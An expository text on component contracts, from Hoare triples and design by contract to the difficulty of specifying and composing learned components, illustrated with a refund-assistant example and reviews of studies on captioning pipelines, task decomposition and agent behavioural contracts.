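# Component contracts, behavioural properties and integrity constraints for composing AI systems

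## Components, contracts and a running example

A component contract states explicitly what a piece of software assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. Contracts let engineers build systems from parts that other people made without studying how each part works inside. The idea grew out of attempts in the 1960s to prove programs correct, became a programming method in the 1980s, and spread in the 1990s to software components that companies buy and sell. It presupposes that somebody can write down what each part does. Many systems now contain classifiers and language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody has written down what these parts do. The classical version of the idea comes first here because it is needed to judge how much still applies to such systems.

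### What counts as a component

Clemens Szyperski, in the chapter *What a component is and is not*, defines a component as "a unit of composition with contractually specified interfaces and explicit context dependencies only". Users must also be able to deploy the component on its own, and third parties, who may know nothing about how it was built, must be able to combine it with others. This definition came out of a workshop at a 1996 conference on object-oriented programming, and the textbook chapter *What are Software Components?* calls it the most widely adopted one.

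An interface is the set of access points through which other software uses the component. It needs a contract because the people who build a component and the people who build its clients usually never meet and have only the contract in common. Context dependencies are whatever the component needs from the place where it runs, such as other interfaces or a particular platform, and the word "only" rules out undeclared needs. Szyperski gives the example of a queue that must keep its items in stable storage. Its contract has to state that the queue works only when connected to such storage, and that whatever goes in through the "enqueue" interface can come out through the "dequeue" interface. Neither interface's own description could contain the second statement, so a component's contract is more than its interface descriptions combined.

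Other authors adjust the definition to their purposes. Groß, in *Built-in Contract Testing in Component-based Application Engineering*, drops the requirement of independent deployment. Bachman, Bass and colleagues (2000), in *Technical Concepts of Component-Based Software Engineering*, add that a component must follow a shared set of rules for how parts interact. Every version still describes a separately built part that others use only through its interface.

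### Hoare triples and design by contract

The logic underneath is older than the components. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced a notation that computer scientists now write as

{P} C {Q}

and read as follows: if P is true before program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition.

Hoare's worked example divides one non-negative whole number x by another, y, through repeated subtraction. It leaves a quotient q and a remainder r:

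```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y <= r do
    r := r - y;  q := q + 1
```

For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and the loop stops there because 2 is less than 5. At every stage x = r + y × q: 17 is 17 + 0, then 12 + 5, then 7 + 10, then 2 + 15. A condition that survives each pass in this way is an invariant of the loop. The postcondition is just the invariant together with the fact that the loop has stopped:

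{true} C {x = r + y × q and r < y}

The precondition "true" is a little too weak because it requires nothing of the caller. If y is 0, the loop keeps subtracting 0 and never ends. The triple still holds because it covers only runs that finish, a gap that Hoare pointed out. A caller who wants an answer needs the precondition y > 0. Then r shrinks by at least one on each pass, so the loop must end.

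In the mid-1980s Bertrand Meyer turned this logic into a working method, design by contract, and built it into the programming language Eiffel. In Meyer's commercial metaphor, the calling code is the client and the called code is the supplier. The client must satisfy the precondition, which the supplier may take for granted, and the supplier must ensure the postcondition in return. Meyer's method also adds an invariant for the component as a whole, which *Specification, Implementation, and Deployment of Components* describes as the global constraints that the component will maintain. The invariant holds before and after every call to any of the component's operations.

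Relying on a precondition without checking it goes against many programmers' habit of testing every input. The course notes *Design by Contract* argue against this habit with the example of a square-root function, which requires the caller to supply a value of at least 0 and contains no test for negative numbers. This is good advice for calls within a program, but not for input from outside it. In lecture slides on the method, Gotshalks (2009) calls it wishful thinking for an input routine to require that a person press a numeric key. Some part of the system has to turn unreliable messages from outside into reliable ones before contracts can apply.

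### What a contract buys

A contract settles whose bug it is, which two teams could otherwise argue about. In Gotshalks's rules, a broken precondition reveals a bug in the client and a broken postcondition reveals a bug in the supplier. For example, if the division routine receives y = 0, the calling code needs fixing, but if it receives 17 and 5 and returns a quotient of 2, the routine itself does.

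A contract also permits substitution. Hoare called repeated subtraction "trivial but inefficient", and any faster routine that meets the same precondition and postcondition can replace it without changes to the callers. The new routine's contract may differ from the old one, as long as it requires no more of the caller and guarantees at least as much. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) applies the same requirement to object types, so any property proved about objects of a type must also hold for objects of its subtypes.

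For large systems, the most important benefit is being able to reason about components without seeing their insides. Hoare's rule of composition lets us conclude {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} from {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}. Anyone who trusts the two triples can derive the result for the pair without looking at C₁ or C₂. Decades later, Hoare (2003) wrote in *Assertions* that strong enough assertions express everything that programmers on either side of an interface need to know about the other.

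Bachman and colleagues observe that an interface written in an ordinary programming language cannot express speed, accuracy or security, and so cannot hide them from clients either. Clients come to depend on how fast a component happens to be, and a slower replacement then breaks them even though it meets every written condition. Bachman and colleagues call this "property bleed" and doubt that anyone can prevent it completely.

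The standard cautionary tale about missing contracts is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. Its guidance unit ran software from Ariane 4 that converted a value called horizontal bias into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four. To save processor time, they left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected, reasoning that physical limits or a large margin of safety made an overflow impossible. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, so the conversion failed and both the active unit and its identical backup shut down.

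Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that a one-line precondition, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, would probably have saved the rocket, since any competent quality team would have checked every call against it. Meyer had designed Eiffel and had an interest in that conclusion, and the web version of the article links to a rebuttal by Ken Garlington. The Inquiry Board's findings support the argument only in part. The Board criticised the unit's specification for omitting the restrictions that followed from its implementation, and wanted such declarations to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. But it also found that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. A written condition helps when somebody compares it with the new surroundings, but a reviewer who found the limit in the code would have had no figure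 in the specification to compare it with.

### The refund assistant

The running example is an assistant that automates refunds for an imaginary online shop. It has three components. A reading model, which is a language model, extracts an order number and a claimed fault from a customer's message. A decision model uses these to propose a refund amount. A payment service, which programmers wrote by hand, pays that amount. A little ordinary code passes values from one component to the next.

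The payment service is the easy part. Its one important operation could have this contract, with amounts in cents:

```
refund(order, amount, request) returns receipt
  requires   the order exists
             0 < amount <= paid(order) - refunded(order)
  ensures    on success: refunded(order) has grown by exactly amount,
                         and no other order has changed
             on failure: nothing has changed
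  invariant  0 <= refunded(order) <= paid(order), for every order
```

If the refunds on an order do not exceed the payment before a call, and the new refund is no larger than the difference, then the refunds do not exceed the payment afterwards, so the invariant still holds. Say a customer paid €60 for a kettle and has already had €20 back. A call for €50 breaks the precondition, so the bug is in the calling code or in whatever supplied its input. If the call is for €40 and the service reports success after crediting €30, the bug is in the service.

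A caller wants to know more about a payment service than its preconditions and postconditions. In 1999 Antoine Beugnard and colleagues sorted component contracts into four levels. *Contract Aware Components, 10 years after* (Beugnard, Jézéquel and Plouzeau, 2010) restates these levels and describes when engineers can usually check each one.

| Level | What it settles | Example for the payment service | Usual time of checking |
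|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Names and types, so that the parts fit together at all | `refund` takes an order number, a whole number of cents and a request number | Before the program runs |
| Behaviour | The effect of each operation | A successful refund raises the order's refund total by exactly the amount | Before the program runs |
| Synchronization | The order in which calls may come | The caller opens a request first and calls `refund` once for each request | Sometimes before, otherwise during the run |
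| Quality of service | Measurable qualities of the operations | 99 calls in 100 return within two seconds | During the run |

Most programming languages enforce the syntax level and leave the rest to the programmer. Groß notes that a component that exports operations called "push" and "pop" passes as a stack regardless of what those operations do. In the refund assistant, a decision model could propose a refund of 40 euros by passing the number 40 to a service that expects cents. The types would match, but the customer would receive 40 cents.

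Beugnard and colleagues concede that the line between behaviour and synchronization is blurry. The table puts "once for each request" under synchronization, but a programmer could also write it as the precondition "the request is still open", which belongs to behaviour. The choice matters little, since the levels are useful mainly for checking coverage. A contract with nothing at one level is probably incomplete. Beugnard and colleagues also list the possible reactions to a violation: ignore it, reject the call, wait, or negotiate new terms. Rejecting the call is the obvious default for a service that moves money.

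The payment contract can hold even when the assistant issues the wrong refund. Suppose the customer with the leaking kettle has also bought a toaster, and the reading model returns the toaster's order number. The toaster order exists and has money left to refund, so every condition in the payment contract holds, and the shop refunds a working toaster. Whether the assistant issues the right refunds depends on contracts for the two models.

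The syntax of those contracts is simple. The reading model returns an order number in the right format and a fault from a fixed list, and the decision model returns a whole number of cents. The reading model's precondition can only be "true", because the model has the same role as Gotshalks's input part and customers can write anything. Its postcondition should be that the order number is the one the customer meant, but no assertion can test this because no variable in the program holds what the customer meant. The decision model's postcondition should be that the amount is fair for the fault. If the shop had a rule that settled this in every case, it could have programmed that rule instead of using a model.

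The older literature has room for weaker claims. Beugnard and colleagues count "quality of result" under quality of service, which would allow a statement such as "the order number is right for 97 messages in 100". Bachman and colleagues describe a 1996 proposal by Mary Shaw for ordinary software. Shaw held that specifications of large components are bound to be incomplete, and suggested recording what people know about a component as a list of credentials, each with a property, a value and a degree of confidence. Either format would suit a learned component. But the rule of composition requires that the middle condition R holds, not that it holds 97 times in 100. Learned components therefore pose the problem of what the two models' contracts should contain and what anyone could then conclude about the whole assistant.

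People discussing that problem easily confuse four terms. A contract states what one component assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. A control parameter is a declared setting that a component's user may adjust to change the component's behaviour, such as the amount above which the decision model passes a case to a person. A context condition is a declared condition on inputs, data or surroundings under which the guarantees hold, such as messages being in English. An integrity constraint is a condition on the state or history of the whole system that no combination of components may violate, such as never paying twice for the same fault.

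Authors use different names for all of these. Szyperski's "context dependencies" cover required interfaces and platforms, but not the kind of data a component can handle. Groß uses "configuration interfaces" for something close to control parameters. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls the two halves of a contract "assumptions" and "promises", while work on assume-guarantee reasoning calls them "assumptions" and "guarantees". The meaning of "contract" also varies. Jézéquel, in *Reifying the Semantic Domains of Component Contracts*, allows it to mean a component specification in any form, and *Multilevel Contracts for Trusted Components* (2010) warns that its meaning shifts between a single component and an assembly of them.

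## Why learned components are hard to specify

Like most learned components, the two models in the refund assistant lack usable postconditions. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) explains why this undermines composition, starting from ordinary software, where engineers can reason from the parts to the whole because a specification determines whether an output is correct for any given input. The paper's example is a program that computes income tax. One component calculates adjusted gross income, another calculates the deductions, and a third writes the return. Tax law determines what each of them should produce. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the bug is in the income component. If every component is correct for the input it receives, the return is correct too.

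Kästner and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they add that fixing a bug should never make the whole program less correct. If a program overstates both income and deductions by €1,000, the errors cancel, and fixing only one of them makes the taxable income wrong. But developers can then use the specification to find the other bug directly.

The next premise is that engineers use machine learning where nobody can write such a specification. No rule decides whether a caption describes a photograph well, and two judges may disagree. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) states that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where software logic cannot express the desired behaviour without external data. An exception is a learned component that factors whole numbers, because a program can check its answer by multiplying the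 factors, and an ordinary postcondition will do. The outputs of the refund assistant's two models cannot be checked in this way.

Finally, even where people agree on the right answer, nobody expects a learned component to give it every time. A tax program that is right for 98% of users is broken, whereas for some hard learning problems 30% would be a good result. Developers therefore report accuracy on a sample of examples, and accuracies do not combine the way Hoare's triples do. Suppose the shop tests both models on the same 100 messages. The reading model identifies the fault correctly in 97, and the decision model, when given the correct faults, proposes a fair amount for 95. Together they could propose a fair amount for anywhere from 92 to 98 messages. The total is 92 if the models fail on different messages and every misread fault leads to an unfair amount. It is 98 if the three misread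 messages are among the decision model's five failures and the wrong fault happens to produce a fair amount each time. This range may not hold for other messages.

If the premises are right, Hoare's rule of composition cannot be applied. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about safety, describing black-box learned components as "the opposite of composable abstractions", to which existing assurance methods do not directly apply.

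### Blenders and teddy bears

Kästner and colleagues take their main case from Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, who studied a system that writes captions for photographs. Its builders trained three components separately:

- The detector receives the photograph and returns a list of words, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a confidence score for each.
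- The language model, a statistical model much simpler than today's, receives the words but never the photograph. It returns the 500 likeliest sentences.
- The ranker receives the photograph and the sentences and picks the best match.

On paper, this is a good modular design. Each interface has clear types, separate teams could work on the parts, and other products could reuse the language model.

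For one photograph, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model turned the word into an odd sentence, which it ranked 108th of its 500. The ranker then chose that sentence even though it contained a low-scoring word, and none of its other leading candidates was much good. Each component did somewhat badly, and each could have made up for the others. In the tax program, an engineer would find the faulty component by comparing each output with its specification, but these components have no specifications to compare with.

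In another photograph, a teddy bear wears glasses near a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Nushi and colleagues corrected the detector's output by removing "computer" and raising the scores of everything actually present to 1.0. The new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", though there was no person in the picture. This probably happened because "glasses", previously at 0.63, now counted for more, and the language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing them, so a sentence with an invented person scored better.

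This case resembles the tax program with two cancelling errors, except that the language model has no second bug. It was meant to produce likely sentences, and captions mention people in glasses more often than bears in glasses.

To test how often correcting a component makes the final captions worse, Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to stand in for better components on 1,000 photographs. The workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed implausible or clumsy sentences, and picked the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the running system, and workers rated the resulting captions.

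| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

On average, better components gave a better system, though the teddy bear is an exception. Correcting the activities did not help, because the language model sometimes had no plausible sentence for a correct verb and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The drops of about one point could be chance. The system's designers knew every interface, but they wrongly expected the detector to matter most and could not predict which repair would help. Finding out took a $1,850 experiment on the whole system.

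Failures are still hard to trace in systems where several language models work together. *BLADE* (2026) compares methods for finding their source. The best one identifies the responsible model in 66.8% of cases and the responsible step in 57.6%.

### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues, writing from experience at Google, sum up the difficulty of maintaining learned models as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input's values changes, retraining may alter the weight of every other input. Changes to learning settings, sampling methods or the choice of training data can have the same effect.

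Chaining models makes them harder to specify. A team that has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem may train a small second model to correct the first one's output, and other teams may then stack further corrections on top. Sculley and colleagues warn of an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. This could easily happen to the refund assistant. Suppose the reading model has always reported leaks as cracks, and the shop trained the decision model on those reports, so the decision model has never received the label "leaking". When engineers correct the reading model, the decision model starts to receive a label it wasn't trained on, and refunds for leaking kettles become erratic. Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of the upstream model until somebody has vetted the new one, though this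 means stale outputs and several versions to maintain.

A recent experiment on language models seems to show the same effect, though less clearly than Yoon and Kim (2026) believe. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, they built a retail-support pipeline from four language model calls: a query rewriter, a planner, a router that chooses which tool to call, and a response writer. They replaced each module's output in turn with a stronger model's answer and found that the router contributed most to failures. Adding five corrected examples to the router's prompt raised their failure index, where lower is better, by 0.24 with GPT-4o mini and by 0.68 with Qwen3-32B, and hardly changed it with Llama 4 Scout. The same treatment applied to the query rewriter lowered the index for all three models, although none of those reductions was statistically significant by itself.

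Adding examples to repair the router, the weakest component in Yoon and Kim's pipeline, made the whole system worse. They explain this with a "Linguistic Contract", in which later modules adapt to the characteristic errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors disrupts them. But when they replaced the router's output with a stronger model's answer, performance improved more than under any other treatment. If the response writer had really depended on the router's mistakes, correct answers should have hurt performance too. It seems likelier that the added examples caused new routing mistakes. The result still shows that a sensible-looking repair to one component can make a system worse, but it comes from a single pipeline design, judged only on its first action.

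*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes, for its analysis, that improving a module's performance never makes the whole system perform worse, which lets developers choose the best model for one module at a time. The captioning averages suggest that this is a fair rule of thumb, but a rule of thumb is not enough for a contract, because substitution has to be safe for every caller.

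### Ordinary software has weak specifications too

Kästner and colleagues answer their own argument by pointing out that ordinary software rarely has the specifications that textbooks describe. Most specifications are informal, many are incomplete and some are wrong, yet engineers still build large systems. The researchers therefore do not conclude that composing learned components is hopeless.

In the early 1990s, telephone companies found that features that worked alone could conflict when combined. Call forwarding and call waiting, for example, each specified what should happen when a call reached a busy line, and a subscriber could have both. Researchers call this a feature interaction. Kästner and colleagues also give an example from the blogging software WordPress. One plugin replaces `[:weather:]` with a forecast, and another replaces `:]` with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first,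 it replaces the end of the weather tag and leaves a mangled post.

It is hard to say what either plugin's author should have written. If both plugins require the original post as input, nobody can use them together. If each has to accept whatever other plugins have done to the post, neither can guarantee anything about the text the blogger wrote. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of plugins, so nobody can examine them all in advance.

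Engineers have nevertheless learned to cope by isolating components, as Android does by preventing apps from accessing each other's files. They also set default rules for resolving conflicts, so that a car whose components output different speeds takes the lowest. They test the assembled system as well as its parts. Kästner and colleagues suggest that each component could come with a test that must pass in any system that includes it.

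Isolation does little to prevent errors in the captioning system. Kästner and colleagues observe that learned components are already largely isolated and exchange only limited messages. The invented person in the teddy-bear caption came from a corrected word list that went through the proper interface in the proper format.

Default resolutions help where one direction is safer than the other. The shop could run two decision models and pay the lower amount, which would limit its losses at the expense of some customers, or it could pass every disagreement to a person. For captions, neither direction is safer. Kästner and colleagues point out that the ranker acts as a resolution mechanism that its builders trained instead of programming. Improving the ranker helped more than improving any other component, but it has no specification either, and it failed to filter out the blender. For 19.2%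 of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the ranker's top ten, so even a perfect choice among those ten would have failed.

Tests of the whole system are the most dependable of these methods, but relying on them takes the most resources. A passing test is evidence about one assembly of components. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, contained 18 learned models in the version that Kästner and colleagues cite. If each model had two versions, there would be 262,144 possible assemblies. If third parties must test every new combination from scratch, they lose most of the benefit of components as Szyperski defines them.

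Checks between the stages seem to help. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that pipelines of language models without clear roles and checks were less accurate than a single competent model, and that adding clear roles and checks improved the pipelines. But most of the failures the pipelines could not recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step.

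Learned components differ most clearly from ordinary software after somebody has found an interaction. A WordPress developer can resolve the interaction between one pair of plugins by adding the rule that the weather plugin runs first. Kästner and colleagues say that engineers can in principle supply a missing specification on demand. After the teddy-bear caption, nobody knows what sentence to add, or to which component's specification. Engineers can still write partial statements for a learned component, such as limits on its output or fairness requirements, which the next section discusses.

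### One model or several

A more radical response is to stop dividing the task. Kästner and colleagues note that people break programs into parts because they cannot keep a large program in mind, and that learning algorithms have no such limit. In machine learning, splitting a task is a design choice that lets developers build in what they know about the problem and reuse existing models. Some entrants in the captioning competition trained a single model instead. If a single model does better, then contracts reduce performance, because they need an interface and an interface leaves out information.

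Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the loss in accuracy when language models solve mathematics problems in several stages. They kept the model, stages and prompts the same and varied only whether the later stages received the original problem. With gemma-3-12B on a standard set of problems, the pipeline solved 15.0% when each stage received only the previous stage's output and 55.5% when every stage also received the problem. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%. That was the largest loss in the main set of tests, but 17 of 20 models showed a clear loss on these problems. All 20 were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters.

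Hiding information makes ordinary components easy to combine, but it can harm a pipeline of learned ones. The decision model in the refund assistant receives the fault "leaking" but not the fact that the customer dropped the kettle first. Better interfaces recover part of the loss. Bu and colleagues in effect added a missing clause to the contract between two stages of a three-stage pipeline when they instructed the stage that lists a problem's quantities to include "every relationship stated between them" as well. The loss for gemma-3-12B fell from 36.5 points to 7.0.

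Results for speech are harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), the single model Qwen3-Omni scored 0.880 for translation into English, against 0.861 and 0.852 for two pipelines of separate models. It also sounded far more natural when translating out of English, scoring 4.32 against 2.66 and 2.41. But the systems contain different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to doing so, because it compares speech models with pipelines that transcribe the speech and pass the text to the same underlying language model. One of the speech models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When a task needs only the words, a pipeline loses little and remains modular.

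For long tasks, splitting can win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that one language model matches or beats several cooperating ones when both get the same amount of computation. Their theoretical argument assumes that the single model makes perfect use of everything in its context, meaning the text it has to work from. Real models get worse as that text grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate when this outweighs what a handoff loses. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that losses add up from step to step. In the simplest case each step adds k tokens (word fragments) to the context, each extra token raises the loss per step by λ, and a handoff costs h and passes on a summary of s tokens. Starting afresh at every step is better once the number of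 steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk)

With the illustrative values h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400, the break-even point is 21.5 steps, so splitting is worthwhile from 22 steps. If longer contexts did no harm, λ would be zero and splitting would never be worthwhile.

Anchan and Sen then had a 20-billion-parameter model keep the running balance of a ledger, either in one long conversation or in chunks of five transactions with a handoff note between them. After 20 transactions, the final balance was right in 49% of the single conversations and 64% of the divided ones. After 100, the figures were 0% and 10%. They predicted a break-even point of 10 transactions for this task but did not test ledgers that short.

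How well a divided task works also depends on who designs the division. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks that divide tasks automatically. They usually did worse than asking one model five times and taking the majority answer, often at ten times the cost. A division designed by experts for one financial task raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5%. It gave each investor's transactions to separate model calls and used ordinary code for the coordination and final comparison. The same design gave the weaker GPT-4o almost no improvement.

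Self-driving cars are the best-known case of the choice between end-to-end and modular designs, but there is little public evidence comparing the two. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that no standard benchmark compares them fairly. The review does find that modular cars lose information, because a perception module typically passes on only a box and a label for each object and drops the surrounding scene. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that EMMA, a driving model built on a language model, handled complex situations much better than a traditional modular system, but that such models can be slow and can misjudge where objects are.

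*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes components that engineers can train together end to end and that exchange learned numerical representations, which carry more information than boxes and labels. The system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and the road layout, to which contracts can refer. An engineer can state and check a condition about the distance to a pedestrian only if some part of the system reports that a pedestrian is there. Waymo's design shows that a system can keep such an interface without forcing all information through it. Waymo (2026) argues that decisions are hard to understand in a system that goes straight from pixels to steering without these intermediate steps, but the company is criticising its competitors' approach and has published no head-to-head test.

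## Behavioural properties a learned component can promise

A behavioural property is a checkable statement about what a component does. A supplier can promise narrow properties of a learned component, and a customer can check them, even when nobody can write down the full requirement, such as what makes a refund fair in every case. Some properties can be checked from a single output, while others require two or more related outputs, a large sample of outputs, or a series of actions, and what a passed test proves depends on which of these it examines.

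### Four kinds of property

The simplest properties concern a single output. When the reading model returns an order number, a few lines of code can confirm that the order exists and belongs to the customer who wrote. A pass proves this only for that reply, but the check takes little enough computation to run on every reply, and the code can refuse any that fail. The model and its check together then have an ordinary postcondition: they return either an order number that exists and belongs to the customer, or no answer. Hoare's rule of composition applies again to this postcondition, so the payment service can rely on the order's existence.

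The drawback is that "no answer" becomes an acceptable result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets out a method for specifying business systems built on language models, in which a contract defines a class of acceptable outcomes. The class includes abstaining and passing the case on, and any outcome in it satisfies the contract. That is sensible, but an assistant that passed every message to a person would satisfy such a contract, so the shop also has to specify how often the assistant may give up. The check would also miss the error if the reading model chose the toaster order instead of the kettle order, since both belong to the same customer. A list of products that can leak would catch that error if the customer had complained of a leak, but not if they had complained of a dent, because toasters can also be dented.

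Other properties relate one output to another. For example, if a customer rewords a message without changing its meaning, the refund should stay the same. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation, and the shop can test it without knowing the right refund. It has someone reword old messages, runs both versions and compares the amounts. If they differ, the assistant has treated identical claims differently, which is a fault whichever amount is right. Matching amounts may still both be wrong, since a decision model that awarded €20 for every claim would always pass.

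Testers have to preserve the meaning when they reword a message, since "it drips a bit" is a milder complaint than "it leaks". Language models can also give different answers to the same message, so the shop should send each original twice to see how much of the disagreement comes from the new wording. Some relations don't involve rewording. Changing the customer's name should leave the refund unchanged, and the refund for a more expensive kettle should never be smaller than the refund for a cheaper one with the same fault.

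Accuracy is a rate over a stated distribution, for example "the order number is the one the customer meant for 97 in 100 of the messages we receive". No program can test this on a single reply, so staff have to draw messages at random, decide which order each customer meant, and count how many the model got right. If it got 97 out of 100 right, the standard exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 91.5% to 99.4%, so a cautious supplier would promise 91%. With 970 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 95.7% and 98.0%. A pass supports a claim about messages drawn in the same way as the sample, with a known risk of error, but doesn't guarantee that the model will get the next message right.

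Promising a rate also makes it harder to settle who is at fault. A single wrong order number would violate an ordinary postcondition. But if the supplier promised 97% accuracy and the shop finds seven errors in the next 100 messages, the supplier can answer that a model with 97% accuracy would make at least seven errors in about 3% of batches of that size.

Once a component takes actions, the shop can also set rules about their order. For example, the assistant must never pay more than €100 before a person has approved the case. A runtime monitor, a program that watches a running system, checks the rule by reading the actions in order. A pass proves that this run obeyed the rule. Any violation of a "never" rule happens at a particular action, so a monitor that sees each action before it takes effect can block it. Rules about what must eventually happen are harder to test. If the rule is that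 every customer must get an answer, no log can show a violation, because the answer might still come. Requiring the answer within 24 hours makes violations detectable.

### Recording how a property is known

Some of these properties hold on every call because code enforces them, while others were only observed to hold, on 97 messages counted in May. The credentials that Shaw introduced in *Truth vs. knowledge* (1996) can record both kinds, because each credential includes a property, its value and a degree of confidence. Shaw built them into UniCon, a language for describing how systems fit together, and made the list of properties extensible because nobody can identify every interesting property in advance.

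Bachman and colleagues give the example ⟨service, sort, demonstrated⟩, which records that the component offers a sorting service and that somebody has demonstrated it in a sample program. The shop's credentials for the refund assistant might look like this, with invented figures:

| Property | Value | How the shop knows |
|---|---|---|
| The order number exists and belongs to the customer | Every accepted reply | Code checks each reply and refuses failures |
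| Rewording a message leaves the amount unchanged | 188 of 200 pairs | Staff reworded 200 messages from May |
| The order number is the one the customer meant | 97 of 100 messages | Staff labelled a random sample from May |
| No payment above €100 comes before a person's approval | Every payment | A runtime monitor blocks the call |

The last column matters more for learned components than for the software Shaw had in mind. Somebody who doubts a claim about a sorting routine can read the code. Reading a model's millions or billions of numerical weights would not settle whether it finds the right order, so the shop has only the measurement and should record its size and date with the result. If staff discover that the model often misreads order numbers typed with spaces, they can measure how often and add a line to the list.

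Credentials can become unwieldy when properties depend on one another. Bachman and colleagues note that a service may be fast only at a certain level of security, and that covering the combinations of N such properties could take up to 2^N entries. As with the accuracies of the two models, the separate rates of 97% for correct order numbers and 94% for consistent amounts do not determine how often a message has both.

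### Contracts for machine-learning libraries

The phrase "contracts for machine learning" had a narrower meaning in two studies from 2023. Both concern the software libraries programmers use to build and train models, and they come from overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at Iowa State University.

In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) collected contracts that programmers had unknowingly broken. They searched the programming forum Stack Overflow for questions about the libraries TensorFlow, scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch. From 51,674 questions containing code, they kept well-rated ones with accepted answers and studied the remaining 1,565 posts by hand. These yielded 413 informal specifications, 359 of them distinct. TensorFlow accounted for 162 and PyTorch for 26.

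The contracts that programmers most often needed either restrict a single argument or fix the order of calls, for example by requiring a program to train a model with `fit` before calling `predict`. Khairunnesa and colleagues consider this good news because tools that extract such contracts from ordinary software already exist. Machine-learning code still differs in that misusing a library may slow training or produce invalid results without causing a crash.

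Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023), in *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs*, built DL Contract, a tool that adds preconditions and postconditions to Keras. Their opening example is a program for recognising handwritten digits that contains three mistakes. It runs without raising an error but reaches only 9.78% accuracy, about as good as guessing among ten digits, while a correct version reaches 99%. One mistake is that the program feeds in raw pixel values from 0 to 255. DL Contract's precondition on the training call requires the largest and smallest values to differ by at most 2. When the program violates this precondition, the programmer sees an error message with advice to divide the data by 255.

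With 15 contracts of this sort, the tool found 259 bugs in 272 faulty programs and raised false alarms on 18 of 257 correct ones. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the false alarms to randomness in training. For example, one contract checks for overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. It reports a violation as soon as the error on held-out data rises between two passes through the training data while the training error does not, which can happen once by chance in a healthy model. Checking the contracts made programs about 15% slower. Twenty people who had used the tool to find and fix bugs gave favourable answers in a survey, but this is weaker evidence than the bug counts.

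These contracts govern the code that trains or calls a model, but a model can learn the wrong thing even when that code is correct. If the shop trained the decision model on two years of stingy refunds, every check in DL Contract could pass and the model would still propose stingy refunds.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, addresses behaviour directly. The framework is for agents, here meaning language models that carry out tasks over several steps with the help of tools. A contract has six parts:

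C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

- P contains the preconditions, which must hold when the session starts. For the refund assistant, the customer has logged in.
- I_hard and I_soft contain invariants, which concern the state at every step. A hard one could be that no other customer's data appears in the conversation, and a soft one that replies stay polite.
- G_hard and G_soft contain governance policies, which concern actions. A hard one could forbid refunds above the price paid, and a soft one could limit the assistant to ten tool calls.
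- R is the recovery mechanism. For a broken soft constraint it gives corrective steps, such as asking the model to rewrite a rude reply. Where it has none to offer, the monitor calls for outside help.

A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but a soft constraint may fail for a while if recovery follows. Contracts don't list postconditions separately. Bhardwaj instead derives the postcondition from the invariants, as the set of final states in which they all hold. A contract made up of prohibitions therefore permits an agent that does nothing, unless its writer adds a constraint that requires completing the task.

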